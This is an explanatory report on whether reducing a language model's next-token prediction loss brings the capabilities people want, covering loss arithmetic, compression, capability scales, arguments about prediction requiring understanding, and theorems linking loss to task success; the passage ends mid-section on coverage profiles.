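# Does lowering a language model's prediction loss bring the capabilities people want, and how can one tell?

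## What a training loss measures, and what is being asked of it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. In the first stage of training, a developer feeds the model a very large body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to predict that text better. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model predicts.

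People want a language model to fix software, solve problems, answer truthfully and behave well. Almost nobody wants the predictions themselves, except for autocomplete. Developers work to lower the loss because models with a lower loss have usually been better at the things people want. *Language Models*, a guide for general readers (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), singles out as striking that large models' scores on many other tasks rise as the models get better at prediction. It is much less clear whether every reduction in loss brings such gains, and whether they extend to everything people want.

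### From a sentence to a number

Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The usual way to build the vocabulary, or set of possible tokens, as Serrano and colleagues describe it, is to start with single characters and repeatedly add the most frequent pair of adjacent units as a new unit until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A frequent word ends up as one token and a rare word as several.

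*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gave the following probabilities, invented for this report, to the tokens that came next.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Minus its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
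| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.30. In general, for a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t).

A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it probability 1, and a lot if the model gave it a probability near 0. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 10, which means that on average the model did as well as one that spread its probability evenly over ten candidate tokens at every position.

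The loss is an average over the tokens, so it doesn't matter which prediction improves. The loss would have dropped to 2.13 if the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.20, or if it had instead given 0.20 to the opening "I". A better guess about what people like can therefore lower the loss by the same amount as a better guess about how sentences begin, and you can't tell from the size of the drop what the model learned.

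The logarithm also ties prediction to compression. With a suitable code, a token to which the model assigns probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. Coded this way, the whole sentence takes about 13.3 bits, compared with 184 bits when its 23 characters are stored at the usual one byte each. Because of this link, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, can describe the core of modern AI as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

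Dividing 13.3 bits by 23 bytes gives 0.58 bits per byte. Unlike the per-token loss, this measure does not depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose another tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and a model gives "choc" the 0.10 probability that "chocolate" had before, then gives "olate" a probability of almost 1. The prediction is no better, and bits per byte stay at 0.58. But the same total loss is now averaged over five tokens instead of four, so the per-token loss falls from 2.30 to 1.84 and the perplexity from 10 to 6.3.

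That conversion removes only one obstacle to comparing models from different companies. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that differences in training methods and data sets between model families also affect the scores.

A model's loss also depends on the text it is measured on. A model can memorise passages it has trained on, so researchers measure the loss on held-out text, which they have kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes OpenAI's recently published record, which covers 13 base models and uses one fixed held-out set from the company's own codebase. A model's loss on one company's code may differ from its loss on novels or medical advice. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) therefore built a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546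 domains of English and code, including the hundred largest communities on Reddit.

On ordinary text no model can reach a loss of zero, because people can continue most sentences in many ways. The expected loss splits exactly into two parts:

expected loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text.

The entropy is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The divergence is the extra loss from any difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and training can reduce only this part. Nobody knows the entropy of a large body of human writing, so one cannot tell from a loss of 2.30 how much the model still has to learn.

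### How training lowers the loss

A language model contains many adjustable numbers called parameters, up to trillions in the largest models. Training sets them by gradient descent. The training program runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss. It then uses calculus to find the gradient, which lists how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if each parameter were increased slightly. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with a fresh batch. Serrano and colleagues compare this to hiking in the mountains on a pitch-dark night with orders to find the deepest valley. The hiker feels for the steepest way down, takes a small step and feels again.

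Height in this picture represents only the loss on the training text, so skill at arithmetic affects a training step only to the extent that it helps the model predict the text in that batch.

Developers call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. Given a question, a base model continues the text in some likely way, which may be an answer or more questions. Post-training covers everything the developer does afterwards. In fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of the responses the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

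According to Serrano and colleagues, training models to predict text before teaching them other tasks became common after Peters and colleagues found in 2018 that it gave much better results on tasks such as answering questions about a paragraph. Raschka writes that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model use it.

The loss figures that laboratories publish describe only the base model. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that these figures do not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

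### What people want from a lower loss

Three different wishes tend to go under the single word "better".

One is for high scores on downstream tasks, which are tasks that people care about and score separately from the loss, such as solving school math problems, repairing software, or answering questions about a legal document. A tester can give these tasks directly to a base model, usually with a few solved examples before the question, or to the finished product after post-training.

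People also want a base model that post-training can turn into a strong one. The finished model's scores are a poor guide to this because they reflect both pretraining and post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't show whether a base model with a lower loss would have gained even more from the same training.

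A measure called pass@N gets closer to that potential. The tester draws N answers from the model to the same question and checks whether at least one is correct. If each answer has an independent chance p of being correct, then

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

One base model might solve a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and another once in 100. Given a single attempt, both almost always fail. Given 100 attempts, the weaker model finds a solution about 1% of the time and the stronger one 63% of the time. This difference matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model produces. Coverage is the extent to which a model gives good answers enough probability to appear within N samples. A fall in loss could greatly improve coverage while barely changing an ordinary test score.

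People also want models to behave well, and truthfulness is the clearest example. The loss rewards a model for matching what people wrote, so when most writers on a subject repeat the same mistake, the model has to expect that mistake to predict them well. Serrano and colleagues trace invented facts, or "hallucinations", partly to this objective. The closest thing to a fact inside a language model is a tendency for certain words to follow others, and when the prompt does not bring out the right words, the model still produces fluent ones. A better predictor may still be easier to make truthful, but evidence about test scores cannot by itself show that a model behaves well.

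### The next step and the finished model

Each of these wishes raises a local question and a global one. The local question is whether the next small training step, chosen because it lowers the training loss, will also improve what people want. When they want a lower loss on a chosen task, researchers can measure how closely the direction that lowers the training loss agrees with the direction that lowers the task loss. This agreement is called gradient alignment. The global question is whether the finished model has what its makers wanted.

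Whether a capability improves at each step of training and whether the finished model has it are questions that can have different answers. Suppose the night hiker wants to reach a particular hut but still walks only by the slope underfoot. The way down may lead away from the hut for an hour and still end at its door, or lead towards it at every step and stop in a hollow two miles short. Similarly, a model could go through a long stretch of training without getting better at arithmetic and still finish good at it, or improve at every step and finish poor at it.

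The total change in a task score over a run is the sum of the changes at each step, so measuring every step would also answer the global question. In practice, researchers measure only a few of the many steps, and an improvement at one of them doesn't show whether the score improved over the whole run.

Answering the global question also involves a comparison, and comparing two finished models is more informative than comparing a trained model with its own random starting point, which it beats at nearly everything. The comparison can test whether the model with the lower loss has more of the capabilities people want, and whether two models with the same loss have them to the same degree.

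### The trouble with capability scales

Any of these comparisons needs a measure of capability, and the simplest is accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right. Accuracy and loss can rank two models differently, even on the same questions. For example, a test might have one-token answers and count the model's most probable token as its reply. Model A always assigns the right answer a probability of 0.4 and never assigns a wrong one more than 0.3, so it scores 100% with an average loss of 0.92. Model B assigns the right answer 0.9 on four questions out of five, but on the fifth it assigns the right answer 0.3 and a wrong one 0.6. It scores 80%, with a lower average loss of 0.33.

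pass@N adds a further choice, the number of attempts. A model that always solves half the questions on a test and never solves the rest scores 50% with one attempt and 50% with a hundred. A model with a 5% chance on every question scores 5% with one attempt and 99.4% with a hundred. Which of them is more capable depends on N.

Measures that rank models in the same order can still disagree about how far apart the models are. Suppose each question on a test has one correct answer, ten tokens long, and a model gives all ten tokens the same probability. Its chance of producing the answer is then e^(−10 × loss), where the loss is measured per answer token. The results for three models with equally spaced losses are as follows.

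| Loss on the answer tokens | Perplexity | Accuracy, one attempt | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.7% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 36.8% | over 99.9% |

The second reduction in loss raised accuracy more than seven times as much as the first, but the first produced nearly all of the gain in pass@100. Both raised the logarithm of accuracy by exactly the same amount, since each multiplied the chance of success by 7.4. All three descriptions are correct, so whether further reductions in loss help more or less than earlier ones depends on the measure used.

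An index that pools many tests evens out the quirks of any single one. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. The research group fits an equation of this form to a large table of results:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The factor α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, one more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, a second to 88%, and a third to 95%.

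The numbers on the scale are partly a convention, like degrees Celsius. In Epoch AI's table, based on September 2026 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. Neither score has the margin of error given for the other models, so these two apparently fix the scale. In the same table, GPT-4o scores about 129 and o3 scores 147, a gap of 18 points, compared with 22 in Lorica's figures.

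More fundamentally, Epoch AI's choice of an S-shaped curve determines what counts as an equal step. The index rises by 18 points from GPT-4o to o3, and by 15 from o3 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, so the earlier advance looks a little larger. If we relabel the scale so that the number doubles with every ten ECI points, and adjust the curve to match, the new equation fits every benchmark score equally well and ranks the models in the same order, but the later advance becomes more than two and a half times the earlier one. Benchmark results alone cannot decide between the two scales. Claims that capability rose by so many points for a given fall in loss, or that the gains are speeding up or running out, therefore depend on the scale chosen.

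## Arguments that predicting text well requires understanding it

Some researchers think the link between loss and ability follows from the task itself, so one can argue for it without running a benchmark. People write about things they know, have reasoned about or have watched happen. These researchers argue that a program that keeps getting better at predicting such writing must eventually draw on the same knowledge and reasoning.

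### Prediction as compression

The argument comes from the link between prediction and compression. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain how arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress text. To encode "I really like chocolate", with the same probabilities as before, the coder starts with the numbers between 0 and 1 and gives every possible first token a slice as wide as its probability. "I" gets a slice 0.10 wide. The coder divides that slice in the same way for the second token, so "really" gets 2% of it, and continues until the slice for the whole sentence is 0.0001 wide. Any number in this last slice identifies the sentence, and writing one down takes 14 or 15 binary digits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the text exactly.

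A model that predicts text better can encode it in fewer digits. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea that compression is related to intelligence from Claude Shannon's work of 1948 to a 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test, and then to the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing Wikipedia.

Delétang and colleagues used language models as compressors. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed fragments of photographs to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, an image format. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. A tiny model trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its size but made the photographs more than twice as large. The two models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made Chinchilla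 more general.

These figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the parameters take up 14 gigabytes. This matters because a program can "compress" any text by containing a copy of it. Compression is a sign that the program has found some regularity only if the program has not stored the text.

The equivalence also means that any compressor can serve as a predictor, if one gives more probability to continuations that add fewer bits to the compressed file. This includes gzip, a standard compression tool, which nobody thinks understands what it compresses. The mathematics only restates the loss as a file size. To conclude that predicting text well requires understanding it, one must also assume that once a model has learned the shallow regularities in text, only deep ones remain.

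### Why the last bits might be the deepest

The independent writer Gwern Branwen supplies that premise in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. Branwen uses rough, illustrative figures to describe what a model learns as its loss falls.

| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
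| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals |
| Below 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and genres; samples sound human for a few sentences |

The early gains are large and easy, but later ones are small. In Branwen's example, Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model with no grasp of gendered pronouns would guess between "he" and "she" and lose one bit. That is 0.014 bits per character over the full 73-character sentence, although no human reader would miss the mistake. An inconsistency such as a person being alive in one paragraph and dead ten sentences later adds less than 0.0001 bits per character to the loss.

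Branwen estimates that people can reach a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and the models of the time were more than 0.4 bits worse. That gap would contain everything the models still got wrong, such as what happens to ice cream in a freezer or what a dozen scheming dinner guests want from one another, so the last reductions in loss would be the most valuable.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). In his example, the text of a detective novel stops just before the detective names the criminal, so predicting the next word well requires working out who did it. Sutskever argued that text is a projection of the world, and that to compress it very well, a network has to learn something about the process that produced it. He could also point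 to an early experiment in which OpenAI trained a small network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favorable.

### How little a rare skill moves the average

The criminal's name is one token in a detective novel of perhaps 100,000 tokens. If a model spread its probability evenly over eight suspects, its loss on that token would be ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, higher than that of a model that had solved the case. The difference in average loss over the whole book would be about 0.00002 nats per token.

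In general, if a skill matters on a fraction f of all tokens, and acquiring it raises the probability of the right token from p to q, then

fall in average loss = f × ln(q / p).

Suppose a skill matters on one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the model's probability for the correct token there from 0.1 to 0.9. Since ln 9 is about 2.20, the average loss falls by about 0.00022, for example from 2.3000 to 2.2998. But the success rate on a problem that needs ten such tokens in a row rises from one in ten billion to about 35%.

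Learning a point of style can lower the average loss much more. Suppose a model learns to tell from the top of a web page which kind of quotation marks the site uses, and this raises the probability it gives the correct token from 0.5 to 0.95 for one token in 100. The loss falls by 0.0064, 29 times as much as it fell from learning the rare skill. A drop of 0.01 might come from about 45 rare skills or from one typographical habit that affects one token in 64.

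Even detecting the smaller change, a difference of 0.00022, would take about 21 million tokens of text. This assumes that the gap between two models' log-probabilities varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5, that the tokens are independent, and that a difference counts as detected when it reaches twice its standard error.

Interconnects' *Metaphors for what scaling may solve* takes a hopeful view of the same facts. It suggests that minor changes in loss could be disproportionately valuable, since the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. According to *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), the loss falls so regularly as models grow because natural data contain ever rarer features, which larger models pick up. But rare features aren't necessarily deep. For example,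 a model that has memorized a ten-digit phone number lowers its loss by 23 units each time the number appears, about as much as it would from ten uses of the rare skill.

### A task with no ceiling at the human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that a model trained to predict human text isn't limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky suggests that the internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who wrote that entry only had to multiply 89 by 97. A model sees the product first, so it has to factor 8633 to predict the rest, and factoring is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large.

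More ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists write the results section of a paper by reporting what happened in the laboratory, while a model would have to predict what happened. Writers may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict in a fixed number of computing steps per token. Predicting which mistake someone will make is also harder than making it.

Sutskever reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his view, a good enough predictor has learned how people's thoughts and characters lead them to write what they do. One could then ask it what someone with more insight than anyone in the data would write, and he expects it to extrapolate, though not indefinitely.

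Yudkowsky also claims that the training task is harder than being a human, and several commenters objected. One pointed out that being a human has no upper limit either, because cleverer people predict better and achieve more. Comparing the difficulty of two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done. Predicting the next word almost perfectly is surely harder than getting by as a typical person, but predicting it fairly well may not be. Yudkowsky's defenders retreated to the weaker claim that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. That is right, but rewarding a model for an ability, such as factoring large numbers, doesn't give it a way to acquire that ability.

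### People against small models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments on ordinary web text to measure how well humans predict the next token.

In the first, 60 people worked through passages on a website and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every person. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap between people and models may come from the odd word fragments that tokenizers produce. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers kept only whole-word tokens, though they could not say whether unfamiliar fragments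 were the reason.

The loss measures the probability given to the real token rather than whether the single best guess is right, so the second experiment estimated human perplexity. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 participants instead saw a passage with two candidate continuations, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small. They chose among 11 values from 1% to 99% for how likely the first was compared with the second. A probability can be calculated from such ratios. If someone finds three alternatives each half as likely as the real token and rules out everything else, the real token has a probability of 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.4. The researchers sampled a few alternatives for each passage and weighted them to represent the whole vocabulary.

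People scored worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This estimate is rougher than the first because it covers only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities, which greatly increases their loss.

GPT-2 wrote much worse than a person, and Shlegeris and colleagues explain how it could still predict text better. Writing coherently requires finding a single reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires weighing every plausible one, including many details that don't affect whether a text makes sense. A model can therefore predict the plot worse than a person does and make up for it by better estimating, for instance, how often rare surnames occur.

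So matching human prediction is a poor sign of understanding. Branwen asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted text as well as a person does, but small models that plainly lacked a person's understanding seem to have reached that point already. However, the newer experiments used different units and methods from those behind Branwen's figure. His 0.7 bits falls within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Shannon obtained in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) from people's guesses at the next letter. Shannon used the number of guesses people needed and didn't ask them for probabilities, so poor calibration didn't hurt their scores. The newer experiments fit Yudkowsky's point better, since models that already predicted better than people kept improving.

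### What a perfect predictor needs and what a training run finds

The loss reaches its minimum, the entropy of the text, only when the model's probabilities match the true ones after every possible beginning of a text, including the detective's speech and the list of primes. The argument is therefore sound for a perfect predictor of everything people write, which would need whatever abilities the continuations require.

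The argument weakens quickly when prediction is imperfect. In the earlier example, a skill matters on one token in 10,000. If only one token is ever right at those places, a model that gives it a probability of 0.1 has an average loss 0.00023 higher than it would with full mastery. To conclude from the loss alone that a model gives the right token a higher probability than this, one would have to know that its loss was within 0.00023 of the text's entropy, which is unknown.

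In theory, the Solomonoff predictor would pick up every such skill. As Delétang and colleagues describe it, it averages the predictions of all possible prediction programs, giving a program of length L bits a weight of 2^(−L). However long the text, its total loss in bits exceeds that of any one program by at most that program's length. But no computer can run it. Branwen mentions such universal algorithms as a reason for having doubted the whole argument, which "feels too much like a magic trick". Real models might need more text than exists, or they might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar point in *larger language models may disappoint you*, arguing that the abilities people want might all come only with a last, very small reduction in loss that no realistic amount of computing would achieve.

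Branwen replied by pointing to GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt and had, by Branwen's estimate, about half the loss of GPT-2. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing useful is within reach. But it rests on one model's behavior, and Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted the loss at which the new abilities would appear.

Sutskever has since become more guarded. In a second conversation with Patel in 2025, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models still make. He also doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. These remarks are consistent with the detective example, which concerns what very good prediction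 requires, but they suggest that a model can reduce its loss a long way without what people would call deep understanding.

### The same predictions by different means

The loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs. A model that adds numbers with an algorithm and a model that looks the sums up in a table have the same loss if they output the same probabilities. Likewise, a model may name the murderer in a detective novel because it followed the clues or because its training text included a review that gave away the ending.

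Branwen answers that a table of memorized sums would soon become too large to store. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, which a large model could store, but about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, which it could not. On enough varied text, the smallest solution that predicts sums correctly is addition. This argument is persuasive where there are far more cases than a model can store and the text contains enough of them to matter. Elsewhere a shortcut may be enough, as Branwen concedes in remarking that neural networks "are lazy", meaning that they learn superficial solutions first and learn better ones only when the data require it. Researchers have to examine a network to find out which solution it has learned, as they have done with small models.

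The difference between a model's training objective and the mechanism it learns also weakens the case for dismissing language models as mere next-token predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares their training with predictive coding, the theory that the brain organizes itself by constantly trying to predict its next sensations. If prediction can shape a brain that has a model of the world, then training a network to predict doesn't rule out that it has one too.

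### Errors over long outputs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that good predictions of single tokens add up to good long answers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun argues that each new token has some chance e of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If these chances are independent, and nothing later repairs the damage, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

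P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

LeCun showed the formula on a seminar slide, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%.

The formula also implies that small reductions in loss can be very valuable. Halving e, the probability of a bad token, from 0.1% to 0.05% doubles the length of text a model can produce at the same reliability. If the probability taken from bad tokens is shared proportionally among the acceptable ones, the average loss falls by only about 0.0005.

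Models now write working programs that run to thousands of tokens, so either e has become very small or errors don't simply pile up. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", and Miranda also questions the assumption that errors are permanent. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each token and, once off course, a 10% chance per token of getting back, it is on course about 91% of the time in the long run. Miranda offers such recovery as a hypothesis to test on systems where a checker, such as a proof verifier, can send the model back to try again. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* notes that models reasoning step by step sometimes notice and correct their own wrong answers.

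However, errors can accumulate faster than independence would predict. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found this in repetitive tasks that demand an exact output, where accuracy fell sharply at lengths typically between 10 and 300.

The usual loss doesn't measure how well a model continues its own text. It is computed with the model given text that a person wrote, whereas a model generating text is given its own earlier output, including its mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the consequences in models of that period. Accumulated error grew with roughly the square of the text's length, and when the model always chose its most probable token, this accumulation added more than 70% to its errors. Perplexity tracked the problem poorly, with a correlation of 0.40. Two models with the same loss on human text may therefore differ considerably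 in how well they continue their own.

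## Theorems relating prediction loss to success on tasks

A perfect predictor of human writing would need whatever abilities that writing requires, but no real model predicts perfectly. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to prove how low a model's loss must be for the model to succeed at a task.

Their results concern the divergence, the part of the loss that training can reduce. Its full name is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For true probabilities p and a model's probabilities q,

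KL = the average of ln(p(y) / q(y)) over texts y drawn from p.

Suppose a sentence has two equally likely endings and a model assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The natural logs of the ratios of true probability to model probability are −0.47 and 0.92, and their average, 0.22, is the KL divergence. The model's average loss on the ending is 0.92, and the remaining 0.69 is the entropy.

A small divergence per token adds up over a long text. If a model's loss is 0.01 per token above the minimum, its KL divergence over answers of 1,000 tokens is 10. A log ratio of 10 means that the model produces an answer 22,000 times too rarely.

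### A good predictor that mostly writes noise

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a model with an excellent loss and terrible output. They were writing about images, but the construction carries over to text. Take an excellent language model p and a generator q that picks tokens at random. Before each text, a lottery chooses p with probability 1% and q with probability 99%, and the chosen one writes the whole text. The combined model gives any text the probability 0.01p + 0.99q, which is at least 0.01p. Therefore

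loss of the combined model on a text ≤ loss of p on that text + ln 100.

The noise raises the model's loss by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, per text. On a text of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, even though 99 out of 100 texts the model writes are gibberish. If the lottery instead picks a memorized human text 99% of the time and a poor predictor otherwise, the model produces convincing samples 99% of the time, but its loss hardly differs from the poor predictor's.

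A prompt largely removes the problem, as Theis and colleagues also point out for tasks such as classification. Suppose the noise generator spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, for a loss of 10.8 per token, and p has a loss of 2.3. Before any text appears, the odds are 99 to 1 that it will come from the noise generator. One typical token of ordinary text shifts the odds to about 50 to 1 in favor of p, and a second shifts them to about 250,000 to 1. After those two tokens, the combined model's predictions almost match those of p.

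The lottery has to take place after the prompt to spoil prompted answers as well, and it still adds at most 4.6 to the loss per answer. A single attempt then gives a sensible answer only 1% of the time, although repeated attempts will eventually produce one. A tiny difference in loss per token can therefore accompany a hundredfold difference in reliability on a single attempt, but not an unlimited one. Nobody has suggested that gradient descent builds lotteries like this. The example only rules out any proof that a good loss by itself guarantees good samples.

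### Classification as sentence completion

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, proved a positive result for tasks that amount to completing a sentence. For example, to decide whether a film review is favorable, one can add "This movie is" to the end and look at the probabilities of the next word. Words like "good" should be more probable after a favorable review, and words like "boring" after a hostile one. A simple classifier multiplies each word's probability by a fixed weight, adds the results and uses the sign of the total to classify the review.

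They call a task natural if a classifier of this kind would work well given the true next-word probabilities. Two numbers make this exact. No weight may be larger than B in size, and the classifier's average penalty with the true probabilities may be at most τ. The penalty can be one that is at least 1 for every wrong verdict, so that it is never below the error rate. If the language model's average loss is within ε of the minimum, the best classifier that uses the model's probabilities satisfies

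penalty ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ).

The last symbol, γ, measures how well the training text represents the task. If film reviews of this kind make up a thousandth of the training text, γ is 0.001.

The proof has three steps. First, an error in the model's probabilities changes the penalty by no more than it changes the classifier's total. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits the square of the change in that total to 2B² times the KL divergence on the same review. Third, the proof allows for the worst case, in which the model makes all its prediction errors on film reviews. If γ is 0.001, the divergence on reviews could then be 1,000 times the average.

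Suppose the telling words together have about a tenth of the probability, so the classifier needs weights of about 10. Even if the training text consisted only of such reviews, ε would have to be 0.00005 for the square-root term to fall to 0.10, or ten percentage points of error. If reviews make up a thousandth of the text, ε would have to be 0.00000005. Halving the term requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee useful accuracy in real models, but it does show what matters. For example, a prompt such as "This movie is" helps because it moves probability onto the telling words, which allows smaller weights. Saunshi and colleagues also proved a tighter version, which replaces γ with a measure of how much the model's errors actually concentrate on the task.

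They used the small version of GPT-2 and sentences from film reviews to test the assumption that such tasks are natural. A classifier that used the model's next-word probabilities for at most 30 chosen words, after a prompt, got 85.4% right. One that used the model's full internal representation got 89.4%, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 92.3%. So a few next-word probabilities contain most of the information the model can contribute to this task. Sorting news articles into four topics gave similar results. Both tasks are easy, however. For a harder task, such as deciding whether a program has a bug, it is hard to see which next word would indicate the answer.

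### The same loss with a useless representation

People often build classifiers on a model's internal representation instead of its output probabilities. *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations* (Wu, Lee and Ge, 2023) shows that a low loss guarantees much less in that case.

A language model's final step computes a score, called a logit, for each word, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a classifier depends on the logit of a word whose true probability is 0.00001, and the model assigns the word a probability 100,000 times smaller. The logit falls by about 11.5, enough to change many of the classifier's decisions, but the KL divergence rises by at most 0.00023. Wu and colleagues consider such sensitivity unnatural and exclude it by having the classifier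 ignore logits below a threshold.

In the other counterexample, the model adds a constant to every logit and varies that constant from text to text. Softmax cancels the constant, so the probabilities and the loss don't change, but the shifts could make the logits useless to a classifier with fixed thresholds.

Something in real models must prevent this, and Wu and colleagues found a candidate in GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models. Multiplying the model's representation by a single fixed vector, which they call an anchor vector, gives an estimate of the logarithm of the softmax sum over all but the most probable words. Subtracting this estimate from each logit cancels any shift. On about 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, the squared error of the estimate was usually several orders of magnitude smaller than the quantity itself, though the fit was weaker for two of the models.

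With an anchor vector, and a task in which no example is borderline, they could prove that

error rate ≤ 288 × ε / (μ × b² × Γ²).

Here μ has the same role as γ above, b is the minimum total probability of the ordinary words in the softmax sum, and Γ measures how far every example is from the borderline. With μ = 1, b = 0.5 and Γ = 1, an error rate below 10% requires ε below about 0.00009. The link from loss to success here depends on the model having anchor vectors. The loss doesn't measure this property, and nobody knows why trained models have it. Wu and colleagues add that tasks needing several rounds of reasoning may not fit their assumptions.

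### How often good answers become too rare

Classification needs only one verdict. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied whole answers, which a base model might produce in many attempts before a checker picks the best. They replace the average log ratio with a count of the bad cases. For prompts x and answers y drawn from the data, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N.

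The coverage profile is the share of answers in the data that are at least N times as probable under the data distribution as under the model. Lower is better. The coverage profile describes the upper tail of the ratio between these two probabilities, while KL divergence is the mean of the ratio's logarithm.

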